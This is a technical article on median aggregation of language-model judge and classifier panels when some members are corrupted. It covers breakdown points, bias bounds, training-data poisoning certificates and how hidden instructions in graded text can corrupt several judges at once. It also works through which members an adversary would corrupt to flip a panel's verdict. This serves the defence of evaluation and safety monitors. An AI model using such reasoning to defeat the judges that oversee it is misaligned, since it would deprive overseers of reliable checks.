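# Median aggregation of classifier and judge outputs when some of them are corrupted

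## The panel, the median rule and the kinds of corruption

Median aggregation combines several scores for one item, usually a piece of text, by taking the middle score. The scorers are classifiers and judges. A judge is usually a large language model prompted to grade other text, such as a chatbot's answer to a medical question. A classifier does similar work but outputs only a label or a probability. A panel is a set of n scorers, called members, that score the same item. The median rule sorts the members' scores and compares the middle one with a threshold to decide whether the item passes.

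The median is attractive because a very wrong score shifts it no more than a slightly wrong score on the same side. Statisticians valued it for this property long before language models existed, but the first panels of language-model judges did not use it.

### From one judge to several

A single judge brings the same faults to every item. It may favour longer answers, the answer that comes first, or text from its own model family. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the effect of such faults with a Panel of LLM Evaluators, or PoLL. They compared a panel of three fairly small models from three companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, the usual judge at the time. Li and colleagues had already tried using several judges in 2023, but only with large models and only to choose between two answers.

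Verga and colleagues measured agreement with human annotators on three question-answering datasets using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The panel scored 0.763 on Natural Questions, against GPT-4's 0.627, and 0.906 on TriviaQA, against 0.841. On HotpotQA it scored 0.867 against 0.830, though Haiku alone scored slightly higher, at 0.873. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4 Turbo. Part of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt, since an instruction not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions to 0.725, still below the panel's.

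The general argument for panels is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which states that if voters are each right more often than not and err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. For example, if five independent members are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, disputes the independence assumption and objects that PoLL beat the average judge rather than the best one. The second objection is a little unfair, since PoLL did beat its best member on two of the three datasets above, though only by 0.014 and 0.004.

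### The median rule at work

In PoLL, Verga and colleagues took the majority for verdicts of correct or incorrect. For scores from 1 to 5 they took the mean, because three judges often produced no clear majority. They did not use the median for either. Both methods are still used. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of language models as sources of political information, uses three judges and a two-thirds majority. The documentation for CVS Health's *Panel of LLM Judges*, a software component, lists the mean, maximum, minimum and median as options.

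Suppose five panel members each score the harm in an item from 0 to 10, and the panel rejects the item when the median is 5 or more. A harmless item gets 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, so the median is 2 and the mean is 2.8, both below 5. If the member that gave 6 malfunctions and gives 10, the mean rises to 3.6 and the median stays at 2. If instead the member that gave 1 switches to 10, the scores become 2, 2, 3, 6 and 10. The mean then rises to 4.6, close to rejection, while the median moves up one place, to 3.

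The panel makes a false rejection when it rejects an acceptable item, and a false acceptance when it accepts an unacceptable one. The false rejection rate is the fraction of acceptable items that the panel rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the fraction of unacceptable items that it accepts. If the member that gave 6 had been the only judge, the harmless item above would have been a false rejection.

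With an odd number of members n, the median rule gives the same decision as applying the threshold to each score and taking a majority vote. Suppose a member flags an item when the member's score for it reaches the threshold. If the median reaches the threshold, so do the (n−1)/2 scores ranked above it, which makes at least (n+1)/2 flags, a majority. Conversely, if at least (n+1)/2 members flag the item, at most (n−1)/2 scores lie below the threshold, too few to include the median. In the example, one of the five members flags the harmless item, and three would have to for the panel to flag it.

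Engineers who clean up images with median filters have long relied on this fact. *Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters* (2026) restates it for any rank, not only the median, and *On the representation of stack operators by mathematical morphology* (2025) defines a whole class of filters by the property that they commute with thresholding. The other ranks correspond to k-of-n rules, which reject an item when at least k of n members flag it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses the strictest of these rules, accepting database code only when every judge agrees.

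The mean has no such property. Scores of 4, 4, 4, 10 and 10 have a mean of 6.4 and a median of 4, so a mean rule rejects and a median rule accepts. The median rule correctly discounts the two tens if they come from broken members, but if they come from members who noticed a real violation that the other three overlooked, it discards that evidence, including how sure those two were.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) uses a panel much like the example. Five language models score medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, and an answer counts as critical if any of the seven medians reaches 0.4. By the equivalence, an answer is critical when at least three of the five models give it 0.4 or more on the same kind of harm. The rule flagged 121 of 902 answers (13.4%) to questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. This is a flag rate, and calculating either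 error rate would require labels for which answers are harmful. The vote also assumes that 0.4 means the same thing from every model, but Gemma 3 27B scored social harm at about twice the panel's average, and Qwen2.5-Coder scored informational harm at 40% of the average. Under a common threshold, Gemma is therefore a stricter voter on social harm and Qwen a laxer one on informational harm.

The equivalence does not hold for an even panel. The usual convention takes the midpoint of the two middle scores, so with four members the scores 2, 3, 7 and 9 give a median of 5 and a rejection, while 2, 3, 6 and 9 give 4.5 and an acceptance. Both items have two flags out of four. The size of the middle scores settles the tie, so a single member regains some of the influence that the median was meant to remove. An operator can restore a pure vote by always using the lower of the two middle scores, which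 requires three flags out of four for a rejection, or the upper, which requires two. An odd panel avoids this choice unless one member fails to answer, which leaves an even number of scores.

### Missing and malformed scores

A judge sometimes returns broken formatting, refuses the task, or leaves a field blank, and the software that extracts the score has to substitute a value. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) notes that this value is often zero. Zero means a bad answer on the paper's benchmarks but a harmless one on a harm scale, so this fallback makes a quality panel too strict and a harm panel too lenient.

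Suppose a harmful item would get scores of 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8, with a median of 6, but the member that would have given 7 returns garbage. If the panel replaces the missing score with a zero, the median falls to 4 and the panel wrongly accepts the item. If the panel drops that member, the median of the other four scores is 5, and the panel just rejects the item. If the panel counts the missing score as a flag, the median stays at 6. Scoring refusals as zero is especially risky because a model may well refuse to grade the most harmful texts.

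Researchers mostly discard cases where a judge abstains or fails to return a valid score. *VoirDire* (2026) keeps only judges with valid scores on more than 70% of items, then excludes every item on which any remaining judge failed. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, leave abstentions and failed calls out of their denominators. Kohli instead assigns a random label, which hardly matters when fewer than 0.1% of judgments fail. These are reasonable ways to compare judges, but a panel that screens live traffic has to decide every item, and the items on which its members fail are unlikely to be a random sample.

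When a member of a live panel fails to answer, the cautious course is to ask it again and, if that fails too, to count the missing score as a flag. The missing score should also count towards f, the number of corrupted members on the item. The formal reason, given in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), is that an adversary who can replace data with anything can imitate one who can only erase it. A guarantee that covers f corrupted scores therefore also covers f missing ones, provided the panel fills in some score for each. The drawback is false rejections. If the member that gave the harmless item a 1 and one of those that gave it a 2 had both failed to answer, their two automatic flags, together with the 6, would have led the panel to reject it.

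### Which members go bad, and when

A corrupted member is one whose output on an item may be anything, through failure or malice. The definition does not specify whether the same members are corrupted on every item, and researchers have modelled this in several ways.

In the simplest model, the same f members are corrupted on every item. This can happen, for example, when a vendor ships a faulty update or an attacker takes over a member's server. The operator does not know at first which members are corrupted, but can find out by giving the panel items with known answers and checking which members get them wrong.

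In Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model, chance rather than a fixed list determines which outputs are corrupted. An output comes from the member's ordinary distribution P with probability 1−ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε, the contamination rate, so its overall distribution is (1−ε)P + εQ. Acharya and colleagues apply this model to language-model judges, with a separate rate for each judge. Their experiments use three real judges and corrupt individual scores at rates up to 50%, rather than adding a permanently bad judge. Under this model, f varies from item to item. With five members and ε at 10%, an item has 0.5 corrupted scores on average, but if the failures are independent, about 0.9% of items have a corrupted majority of three or more.

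The harshest assumption is that the corrupted panel members can change from item to item. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that queries n models belonging to different owners. On each query, up to f of the models may return arbitrary outputs, where f is below n/2. The server doesn't know which models these are, and they can change before the next query. The paper counts a decision as wrong if some choice of f models and their outputs could have made it wrong. Defences that rely on each model's past behaviour are ruled out, since a model with a spotless record may be the next to fail.

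Corruption models also differ in what the adversary can see and do. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) distinguishes an adaptive adversary, who reads the data before choosing what to corrupt, from an oblivious one, who must choose beforehand. Huber's model is weaker still, because the bad points must be independent. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) adds that Huber's adversary can only add bad data, whereas an adaptive one can also remove good data. On the harmless item, an adaptive adversary would corrupt the members with low scores rather than the 6, since raising the 6 achieves nothing.

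The median rule uses only the scores for the current item, so for a given f it gives the same protection whether the corrupted members stay the same or change from item to item. A fixed set is still easier to handle, because the operator can identify those members and replace them.

### How corruption gets in

Some corruption starts within a single member, such as a crash, a bad update, a stolen key or a tendency to give everything top marks. Panels handle this kind best, because members from different vendors usually have no reason to fail at the same time.

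Corruption can also come from the item being graded. The text may contain instructions to its grader, or it may confuse many models. Every member reads the same text, so one item can corrupt several members, and none may be corrupted on the next. Acharya and colleagues partly account for this by letting a judge's chance of failure depend on the prompt and response it is grading.

The third source of corruption is a member's training data, through either deliberate poisoning or ordinary errors that the model learns. Such a fault can go unnoticed until an item triggers it. It can also affect several members at once, because developers train on overlapping collections of text. Acharya and colleagues cite this overlap as a reason not to treat judges as independent. Three members from three companies may therefore provide fewer than three independent judgments.

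### Noise and bias

The mean estimates harm better than the median when each member's score is the true harm plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero. If the noise has variance σ², the mean of five scores has variance 0.2σ² and the median about 0.29σ². In large panels, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's.

Acharya and colleagues checked this by replacing some of their judges' scores with the true score plus normal noise. All the aggregates improved as more scores were replaced, presumably because the noisy true scores were more accurate than the judges' own. The mean did slightly better than the others.

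Biased failure does not average out. Suppose an item's true harm is 2 and each member gets stuck 10% of the time and outputs 10. The mean is then too high by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 on average, whatever the panel's size. A larger panel only makes the mean vary less around that wrong value. The median of a large panel would hardly move, since about nine in ten scores are still sound.

Acharya and colleagues go further and prove that the mean's bias under contamination has no upper limit. A single bad score can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean has the lowest possible breakdown point (the smallest corrupted fraction that can move an aggregate arbitrarily far). But the proof applies only when scores can fall outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, one bad member in five can shift the mean by two points at most, and software can enforce that limit simply by rejecting out-of-range scores. When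 Acharya and colleagues tested failures that stay within the scale, such as all zeros or the mirror image of the true score, the mean's typical error stayed within 0.3 points of their robust alternative's. The gaps of one to three orders of magnitude in their results come from corrupted scores far outside the range.

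## How many corrupted members a median can tolerate

A minority of corrupted members can barely move the median when the other members' scores agree closely, but can move it enough to change the panel's decision when those scores are spread out.

### The rank bound

In an odd panel of n = 2m+1 members, the median is the score of rank m+1. If f of the scores change to arbitrary values, with f at most m, the new median lies between the original scores of rank m+1−f and m+1+f.

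Both limits follow from counting. At least m+1+f of the original scores are no higher than the score of rank m+1+f. After f changes, at least m+1 of these remain, which is a majority of the panel, so the new median is no higher than that score. This is the upper limit, and counting from the other end gives the lower one. An adversary reaches the upper limit by replacing the f lowest scores with the maximum score, and the lower limit by replacing the f highest with the minimum.

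The harmless item from the previous section had scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, so m is 2 and the median has rank 3. One corruption can move the median only as far as the original scores at ranks 2 and 4, so it stays between 2 and 3. Raising the 1 to 10, for example, moves it to 3. Two corruptions can move it anywhere from 1 to 6. If an adversary raises the 1 and one of the 2s to 10, the scores become 2, 3, 6, 10 and 10. The median is then 6 and the panel rejects the item, although fewer than half of its members are corrupted.

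The deciding score of 6 comes from an honest member, which here means only one that is not corrupted. As long as the corrupted members are a minority, they can at worst move the median to the highest or lowest honest score. If all five members had originally scored the item 2, corrupting two of them would not have changed the median.

A similar limit holds for outputs that have no natural order, such as rankings. Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025), in *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces*, define the median of a set of objects as the object with the smallest total distance to them, which for numbers is the ordinary median. They prove that if k of n objects change, with k below n/2, the median moves by at most 4/(n−2k) times the total distance of the unchanged objects from their own median. Because this limit is so general, it is less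 precise than the rank bound. When the two lowest scores of the harmless item change, the unchanged scores are 2, 3 and 6, their distances from 3 add up to 4, and the limit is 16 points on a 10-point scale. The rank bound limits the upward move to 4 points, which is exactly how far the median moved.

### The breakdown point

The median of 2m+1 scores always stays within the range of the honest scores when m are corrupted, but an adversary who controls m+1 can put it anywhere. The breakdown point of an odd panel is therefore (m+1)/(2m+1), which is 3/5 for five members and 6/11 for eleven, and approaches one half as the panel grows. Nienkötter and colleagues give a formula that also covers even panels, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where n is the number of members and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For four members it gives 2/4, so a panel of four tolerates one corrupted member, the same number as a panel of three.

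*The Robustness of Estimator Composition* (Tang and Phillips, 2016) quotes three informal definitions of the breakdown point, one of which refers to the smallest fraction of bad data that can break an estimator and another to the largest fraction that cannot. In the paper's example with eleven numbers, the median withstands five changes and fails at six, so its breakdown point is either 5/11 or 6/11, depending on the definition. The difference between these fractions vanishes for large samples, but in a small panel one member matters, so it's safer to state the tolerance as a number of members.

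Strictly speaking, an aggregate of scores from 0 to 10 has no breakdown point, because it cannot move arbitrarily far. Nienkötter and colleagues make this point about bounded distances in general. Tang and Phillips use a second count that works on a bounded scale, the smallest number of scores an adversary must change to give the aggregate any value they like. For five scores, this number is three for the median and five for the mean, because the mean reaches 10 only if every score is 10. This does not make the mean safer, because an adversary who wants a particular decision only has to move the aggregate across the threshold.

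### Why no rule survives a corrupted majority

Suppose two of five members score an item 2 and the other three score it 8. The true harm could be 8, with the two corrupted, or 2, with the three corrupted. A rule that uses only the scores must return the same value in both cases, because the scores are identical. It therefore can't withstand three corrupted members out of five, since that would require returning about 8 in the first case and about 2 in the second.

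A median fails if exactly half the members of an even-sized panel are corrupted. If two members give a score of 2 and two give 8, either pair could be the honest one. No other formula would help, because the honest members in this example agree perfectly, which is the easiest case for any rule.

An operator can tolerate corruption in half or more of the members only with information from outside the scores, such as results on items with known answers or a reason to trust some members more. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa propose a weighted median that bases each member's weight on its past agreement with human judgments. A weighted median fails once the corrupted members hold half of the total weight, regardless of their number. If one member has weight 0.4 and four have 0.15 each, the median tolerates three corrupted light members, which together hold 0.45, but fails if the heavy member and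 one light member are corrupted. The operator therefore depends on the heavy member staying uncorrupted, and a good record does not justify relying on it if the corrupted members can change from one query to the next, as Dhasade and colleagues assume.

The published formula can also be ambiguous. It selects the score at which the cumulative weight is closest to one half, and Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa state that it reduces to the ordinary median when the weights are equal. With five equal weights, however, the cumulative weight is 0.4 at the second-lowest score and 0.6 at the middle one. These are equally close to one half, so the formula does not determine which score to return.

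### Maximum bias

The rank bound applies to an item whose honest scores are known. Estimating the damage in advance requires an assumption about how honest scores spread, and the usual one is again normal noise with standard deviation σ around the true harm. The worst case in Huber's contamination model is that all the corrupted scores, a fraction ε of the total, lie on the same side of the honest ones, for example far above them.

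In a very large panel, half of all scores lie below the median. If the corrupted scores are all far above it, only honest scores lie below. Let x be the distance of the median from the true harm, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then (1−ε)Φ(x/σ) = 1/2, and solving for x gives the maximum bias:

B(ε) = σ Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1−ε)))

The median's bias is about 0.14σ at 10% contamination and 0.97σ at 40%. An adaptive adversary does more damage by corrupting the members that gave the lowest scores. If it corrupts a fraction ε of the members, the median moves up to the 1/2 + ε quantile of the honest scores, a bias of σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + ε).

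| Corrupted share | Bias in Huber's model | Bias if the lowest scorers are the corrupted ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.25σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 0.52σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ | 0.84σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 1.28σ |

The formulas hold for very large panels and are approximately correct for panels of five. If one of five members, chosen without regard to the scores, always gives a 10, the median is on average 0.30σ too high. With two such members, it is 0.85σ too high. If the adversary instead picks the lowest scorers, the average errors are 0.50σ for one member and 1.16σ for two.

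Suppose σ is 2 points and an item's true harm is 4.5, half a point below the rejection threshold. In Huber's model, a large panel can be pushed into rejecting the item once about one member in six is corrupted, which is far below the breakdown point. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, consider the maximum bias more informative than the breakdown point because it describes what happens at every level of contamination. They add that researchers usually neglect it because it is hard to calculate, but the calculation is easy for a single median. When the corrupted fraction ε is small, the maximum bias of the median is close to 1.25εσ, so each additional percentage point of contamination adds about σ/80.

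The bias grows without limit as ε approaches one half, but it grows slowly because normal noise produces few extreme scores. For panels of finite size, *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives an upper bound on the median's error when k of n scores are corrupted and k is at least a fifth of n. Up to a constant factor, the bound is σ√(log(en/(n−2k))). With 101 members, the square root is about 1.3 for 25 corrupted members and 2.4 for 50, the most the median can tolerate. With 50 members corrupted, the median can rise only as far as the highest of the other 51 scores, which is typically a little more than 2σ above the truth.

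Real judges do not produce normally distributed scores. OLMo-32B, one of the five models in *No-Harm-Jury*, gave 0, 0.2 or 0.5 in 98.5% of its calls, on a scale from 0 to 1. If most members scored like this, the median would tend to stay at 0.2 as scores changed, then jump to 0.5, above the threshold of 0.4, when one more changed. The formula for B(ε) is at best a rough guide to such a panel.

### In what sense the median is optimal

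Huber showed in 1964 that no translation-equivariant rule has a smaller maximum bias than the median when the honest scores have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. A rule is translation equivariant if adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the result, as it does for the mean, the median and every other quantile. *CRIMED* (2023), a study of learning from corrupted rewards, states these conditions.

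The proof refines the argument about corrupted majorities. Suppose one item's true harm is b above some point and another's is b below it. The honest scores for the two items follow overlapping normal curves. If the curves are close enough, an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the scores can fill in what each curve lacks relative to the other. The panel's scores then have the same distribution for both items, so any rule is wrong by at least b on one of them.

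For this to work, the part of one honest curve that lies above the other must have mass at most ε. That mass is (1−ε)(2Φ(b/σ) − 1). Setting it equal to ε gives Φ(b/σ) = 1/(2(1−ε)), so b is exactly the median's maximum bias. An error of this size is therefore unavoidable, and adding members doesn't reduce it.

The result concerns only bias. The median of five honest members' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.54σ, much larger than the maximum bias of 0.14σ at 10% contamination, so a rule that averages the central scores may well do better. The theorem also requires symmetry. On a harm scale, most harmless items get scores near zero, with a few higher ones, and for such skewed scores the theorem no longer guarantees that the median has the smallest worst-case bias.

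### Counting the votes

For a decision, a shift in the median matters only if it crosses the threshold. With n odd, the median rule is a majority vote, and each corruption can take at most one vote from the winning side. If that side has v votes before corruption, it keeps its majority as long as (n+1)/2 of them remain, so up to v − (n+1)/2 corruptions cannot change the decision.

A panel of five therefore tolerates two corruptions if the vote is unanimous, one if it is 4–1, and none if it is 3–2. The common claim that a median of five tolerates two corrupted members is true only for unanimous votes. The harmless item had four votes for acceptance, so changing one score did not change the decision, but changing two reversed it.

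An operator can apply the rule to incoming votes without knowing which members are corrupted. If the panel accepts an item by 4 to 1 and at most one member is corrupted, at least three honest members voted to accept, so a fully honest panel would have accepted it too. The decision could still be wrong, because honest members can all make the same mistake (see the section on shared mistakes).

On a bounded scale, the mean sometimes does better than the median. If a panel rejects at 5 or above, scores of 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5 lead to acceptance by three votes to two. Changing one of the zeros to 10 moves the median from 0 to 5 and the mean from 2 to 4, so only the median rule rejects. The median does better with scores of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Raising the two lowest to 10 moves the median from 2 to 3 and the mean from 1.8 to 5.4, so only the mean rule rejects. The median does well when the honest members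 agree on the decision, but it gains nothing when their scores are far below the threshold.

The vote count also bounds the whole panel's error rate under attack. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted by an Adversary* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) defines the margin on an item as the votes for the correct label minus the votes for its closest rival. A corrupted member can move one vote from the correct label to the rival, which reduces the margin by 2. With at most c corrupted members, every item whose margin exceeds 2c stays correct. To calculate the bound, the operator counts the items in a clean, labelled set that have a margin of 2c or less and treats them all as errors.

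In their example, 25 classifiers decide whether a printed character is italic. They get about 6% of 5,248 test characters wrong when none are corrupted, and the count puts the error at no more than 10% when five are. The test set is only a sample, so the true limit could be higher, but by the inequality that Mesterharm and colleagues use, there is at most a 5% chance that it is more than 1.7 percentage points higher. Unlike Condorcet's theorem, the bound does not require the members to err independently, because the margins on the test items already include any shared mistakes. The test items must still resemble later ones for the bound to hold.

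### Two bad jurors out of five

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa claim more for their panel of five than the vote count supports. They correctly observe that the lowest and highest of five scores can change without affecting the median as long as the three central scores stay fixed. From this they conclude that if at most two jurors are unreliable, the result equals the median of the three reliable ones, so two bad jurors "cannot corrupt the verdict".

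Two bad jurors out of five can change the result if both give high scores. Suppose an answer counts as critical when the median is above 0.4, and the three reliable jurors give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, with a median of 0.2. If one bad juror gives 0 and the other 0.9, the median of all five is still 0.2. If both give 0.9, the ordered scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, so the median rises to 0.5 and the answer counts as critical.

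The proposition holds when the bad jurors err on opposite sides of the reliable median. When they err on the same side, the result is only guaranteed to lie between the lowest and highest reliable scores. The bad jurors still cannot change the verdict if the three reliable scores are all on the same side of the threshold, since those three are a majority. The paper's related claim that one juror alone cannot move a five-juror median is also too strong. One juror can move it to the next score up or down, which changes the verdict if the threshold lies between the old and new medians.

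Two jurors in this panel could realistically err in the same direction. On psychological harm, Gemma 3 27B scored 1.51 times the jury's average and Qwen2.5-Coder 1.52 times, while Ministral 14B and OLMo-32B scored slightly more than half the average. These are averages over thousands of answers, and without physicians' labels we can't tell which pair is closer to the truth. But if Gemma and Qwen both score the same answer too high, the panel's median is the most severe of the other three scores. If Ministral and OLMo both score it too low, the median is the mildest of the other three.

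The software could produce the same kind of error. According to Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, it would have recorded a score of zero on every kind of harm for any juror whose output was still unreadable after two retries. Two such failures would always err in the same direction, towards leniency. Every juror eventually gave a readable score, so the software never used this fallback.

### Panels of panels

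Operators sometimes take medians in stages. They might query each of three models with three different prompts, take the median for each model, and then take the median of the three results. This arrangement tolerates fewer corruptions than a single median of all nine scores. An adversary who corrupts two of a model's three scores controls that model's median, and an adversary who controls two of the three medians controls the final result. Four well-placed corruptions are therefore enough, compared with five for a single median.

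Three corruptions are never enough, since they can capture only one group. In general, with N groups of k members each, where N and k are odd, the adversary must corrupt (k+1)/2 members in each of (N+1)/2 groups. For five groups of five, that is 9 of the 25 members, while a flat panel of 25 fails only when 13 are corrupted.

Tang and Phillips prove that, under mild conditions, the breakdown points of successive stages multiply. As the groups grow large, the breakdown point approaches 1/4 for two stages of medians and 1/8 for three. The conditions exclude other percentiles, which are easier to drag in one direction than in the other. For example, taking the 25th percentile within each group and then the 75th percentile across groups gives a breakdown point of 3/16, rather than the 1/16 that multiplying would give, because the direction that is easier to drag in one stage is harder in the other.

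The loss is smaller when corruption is random. There are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine scores are corrupted, and only 27 of these, about 21%, put two in each of two groups. If each score is independently corrupted with probability 10%, corrupted scores control the staged median on about 0.23% of items and the flat median on about 0.09%.

Taking medians in stages can even help if corruption spreads within groups. Suppose an operator uses five prompts for one vendor's model and two prompts each for two other vendors' models. If the operator takes a single median of all nine scores, a fault at the first vendor corrupts five of them, a majority. If the operator first reduces each vendor's scores to their median, the same fault corrupts only one of the three scores that remain.

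### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt members before scoring, by tampering with their training data. If all members learn from the same data, a few poisoned examples may corrupt many of them. In 2021, Levine and Feizi proposed splitting the training data into parts that do not overlap and training one member on each. Each poisoned example can then corrupt at most one member, so the vote count still applies. With two classes and n odd, v − (n+1)/2 poisoned examples cannot change the panel's decision.

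With more than two classes, the number tolerated is half the winning label's lead over its closest rival, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Researchers call this guarantee a certificate because it holds for a particular item whatever the attacker does within the limit. It requires that the attacker cannot influence how the data are split. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for attackers who can change only labels. This version splits the examples without using their labels, so changing a label cannot move an example to another part.

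*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to graphs, where data points are linked to one another. All members may share training data known to be clean, but the defender has to divide the data that might be poisoned into parts. As long as each link or label goes into exactly one part, a poisoned one can still affect only one vote.

For language-model judges, the weakest assumption is that the shared data is clean. Training a separate large model on each part would be extremely expensive, so an operator would more likely fine-tune copies of one pretrained model, each on a different part. The certificate would then cover poisoned fine-tuning examples but not poisoning of the pretraining data, which all members share.

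Mesterharm and colleagues divide the input features among the members instead of the training examples. Their attacker can change up to l features of each item at scoring time, and can choose different features for each item. If 900 features are split evenly among nine members, so that each receives a separate hundred, four corrupted features can affect at most four members. The tolerable l is proportional to n/k, where n is the number of features and k is the number each member receives, so doubling l for a given n requires halving k.

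Overlapping groups of features can tolerate slightly more corruption than separate groups. With one member for every possible choice of 100 features out of 900, a majority of members would be unaffected by up to five corrupted features, instead of four. Mesterharm and colleagues prove that no other arrangement with 100 features per member does better, but this one requires an impractically large number of members. Text judges could similarly read separate passages of a long document, so that an instruction hidden in one passage reaches only one judge. But they would miss any violation that is apparent only when the passages are read together.

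Bagging, a common way to build ensembles, lets the training sets overlap. Each member learns from k examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n available, and the ensemble decides by majority vote. One poisoned example can now affect several members, but in a large data set most small samples still don't contain it. If r examples are poisoned, a sample avoids all of them with probability (1−r/n)^k. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove that modifying r examples cannot change the decision if the winning label's lead, as a fraction of the votes, exceeds 2(1 − (1−r/n)^k). The factor of 2 again arises because corrupting a member can move a vote from one label to another.

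MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. If 100 of them are poisoned and each member trains on a sample of 100, about 15% of the samples contain at least one poisoned image, so the winning label needs a lead of about 31 percentage points. With 1,000 members, Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1%, the share of test images for which the panel's answer is right and certified against 100 poisoned examples. They also show that nobody can certify against more poisoned examples without assuming something about how the members learn. Their certificates hold with high probability rather than with certainty, because they estimate the vote shares from a finite number of members.

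### From votes to scores, and tighter certificates

These certificates concern labels, but they carry over to members that predict a number, because the median of an odd panel exceeds a threshold t exactly when a majority of members vote that it does, each by predicting a number above t. If each member learns from a separate part of the data, a poisoned example can change only one member's prediction, and so at most one vote at each threshold. Therefore r poisoned examples can move the median at most r ranks in either direction among the members' outputs before poisoning, which is the same rank bound as before.

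Suppose eleven members trained in this way give an item scores of 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.1, 3.4 and 4.0. The median is 2.6. Three poisoned examples can move it no lower than 2.1 and no higher than 3.1, the third-lowest and third-highest scores. With a rejection threshold of 5, all eleven members vote to accept, so five poisoned examples cannot change the decision.

All of this assumes that a single bad example gives an attacker full control of a member. Usually it takes more. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many labels the attacker would have to change to switch each member's vote, and then find the fewest changes that would overturn the panel. Suppose five members agree on one of two labels, and switching them takes 4, 7, 9, 12 and 20 changed labels. The attacker must switch three members, which takes at least 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 changes. The panel's decision is therefore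 safe against 19 changed labels, while counting votes alone guarantees safety against only 2. When members choose among many labels, finding the smallest attack is a version of the knapsack problem, which a computer can still solve quickly here.

Splitting the data into as many parts as possible, which is the usual advice, may not give the most protection. Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured how many changed labels half of the correctly classified test images could withstand. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the number was 219 with 10 members and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST it was 356 with 12 members and 82 with 1,200. Counting votes could certify at most 5 changed labels for a panel of ten, so almost all of the protection in the small panels came from the members themselves, each of which had enough data to outweigh many wrong labels.

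These figures come from strongly regularised members, which respond little to individual examples. With weak regularisation, by contrast, more parts gave more protection. In several comparisons, however, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than a panel of models of the same kind. In telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, the single model's certified accuracy was still nearly 80% at the number of changed labels where the best panel's fell to zero.

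The numbers do not apply directly to language-model judges. The calculation covers only changed labels, not altered or added text. It is also exact only for neural networks of infinite width, which behave like a simpler kind of model that can be analysed completely. For networks of finite width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite a bound on the discrepancy that shrinks as the network gets wider. An operator who fine-tunes judges on separate parts of a data set can still rely on the vote count, which is valid however each member learns.

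## Medians of several scores at once

Judges often grade several qualities of an answer at once. HelpSteer 2, a public set of chatbot answers, has human grades for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. A judge that follows this rubric returns a vector of five scores. Vectors have no natural order from lowest to highest, so a panel's vectors have no obvious middle. Statisticians have extended the median to vectors in several ways, which agree for a single score but can differ for more than one.

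### One median per attribute

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each attribute separately. If three judges score an answer (4, 1, 3), (3, 2, 4) and (0, 4, 2) for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the result is (3, 2, 3), which none of them gave.

The rank bound and the vote count from the previous section still hold for each attribute, even if different members are corrupted on different attributes. Suppose three of five judges each misread the rubric for a different attribute. Each of those attributes then has only one wrong score in five, which the median tolerates. For a method that treats each judge's scores as a single vector, three of the five vectors are corrupted.

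However, the coordinate-wise median does not take into account which scores came from the same judge. Suppose three judges check an item for three kinds of violation, and each judge flags a different kind. Each kind gets one flag out of three, so all three medians are zero and the panel accepts an item that every judge would have rejected. No-Harm-Jury, the medical panel from the first section, can fail this way because it takes a separate median for each of seven kinds of harm. An operator can avoid this by having each judge decide whether the whole item is acceptable and then taking a majority of those decisions.

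### The geometric median

The geometric median of the members' score vectors y₁, …, yₙ is the point z that minimises Σ‖z − yᵢ‖, the total straight-line distance to those vectors. When each member gives only one score, it is the ordinary median. Acharya and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. Their method, RoPoLL, keeps PoLL's panel and replaces the mean with the geometric median.

The geometric median can be pictured as the point z where the vectors' pulls cancel, if each vector pulls on z with a force of one regardless of its distance. For the mean, the pull grows in proportion to distance, so one distant vector can move the mean a long way. Moving a corrupted vector further out in the same direction does not change the geometric median. A corrupted minority also cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far, because at a point far from the honest vectors, they all pull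 back in nearly the same direction and outnumber the corrupted ones. The breakdown point is therefore the same as for the ordinary median.

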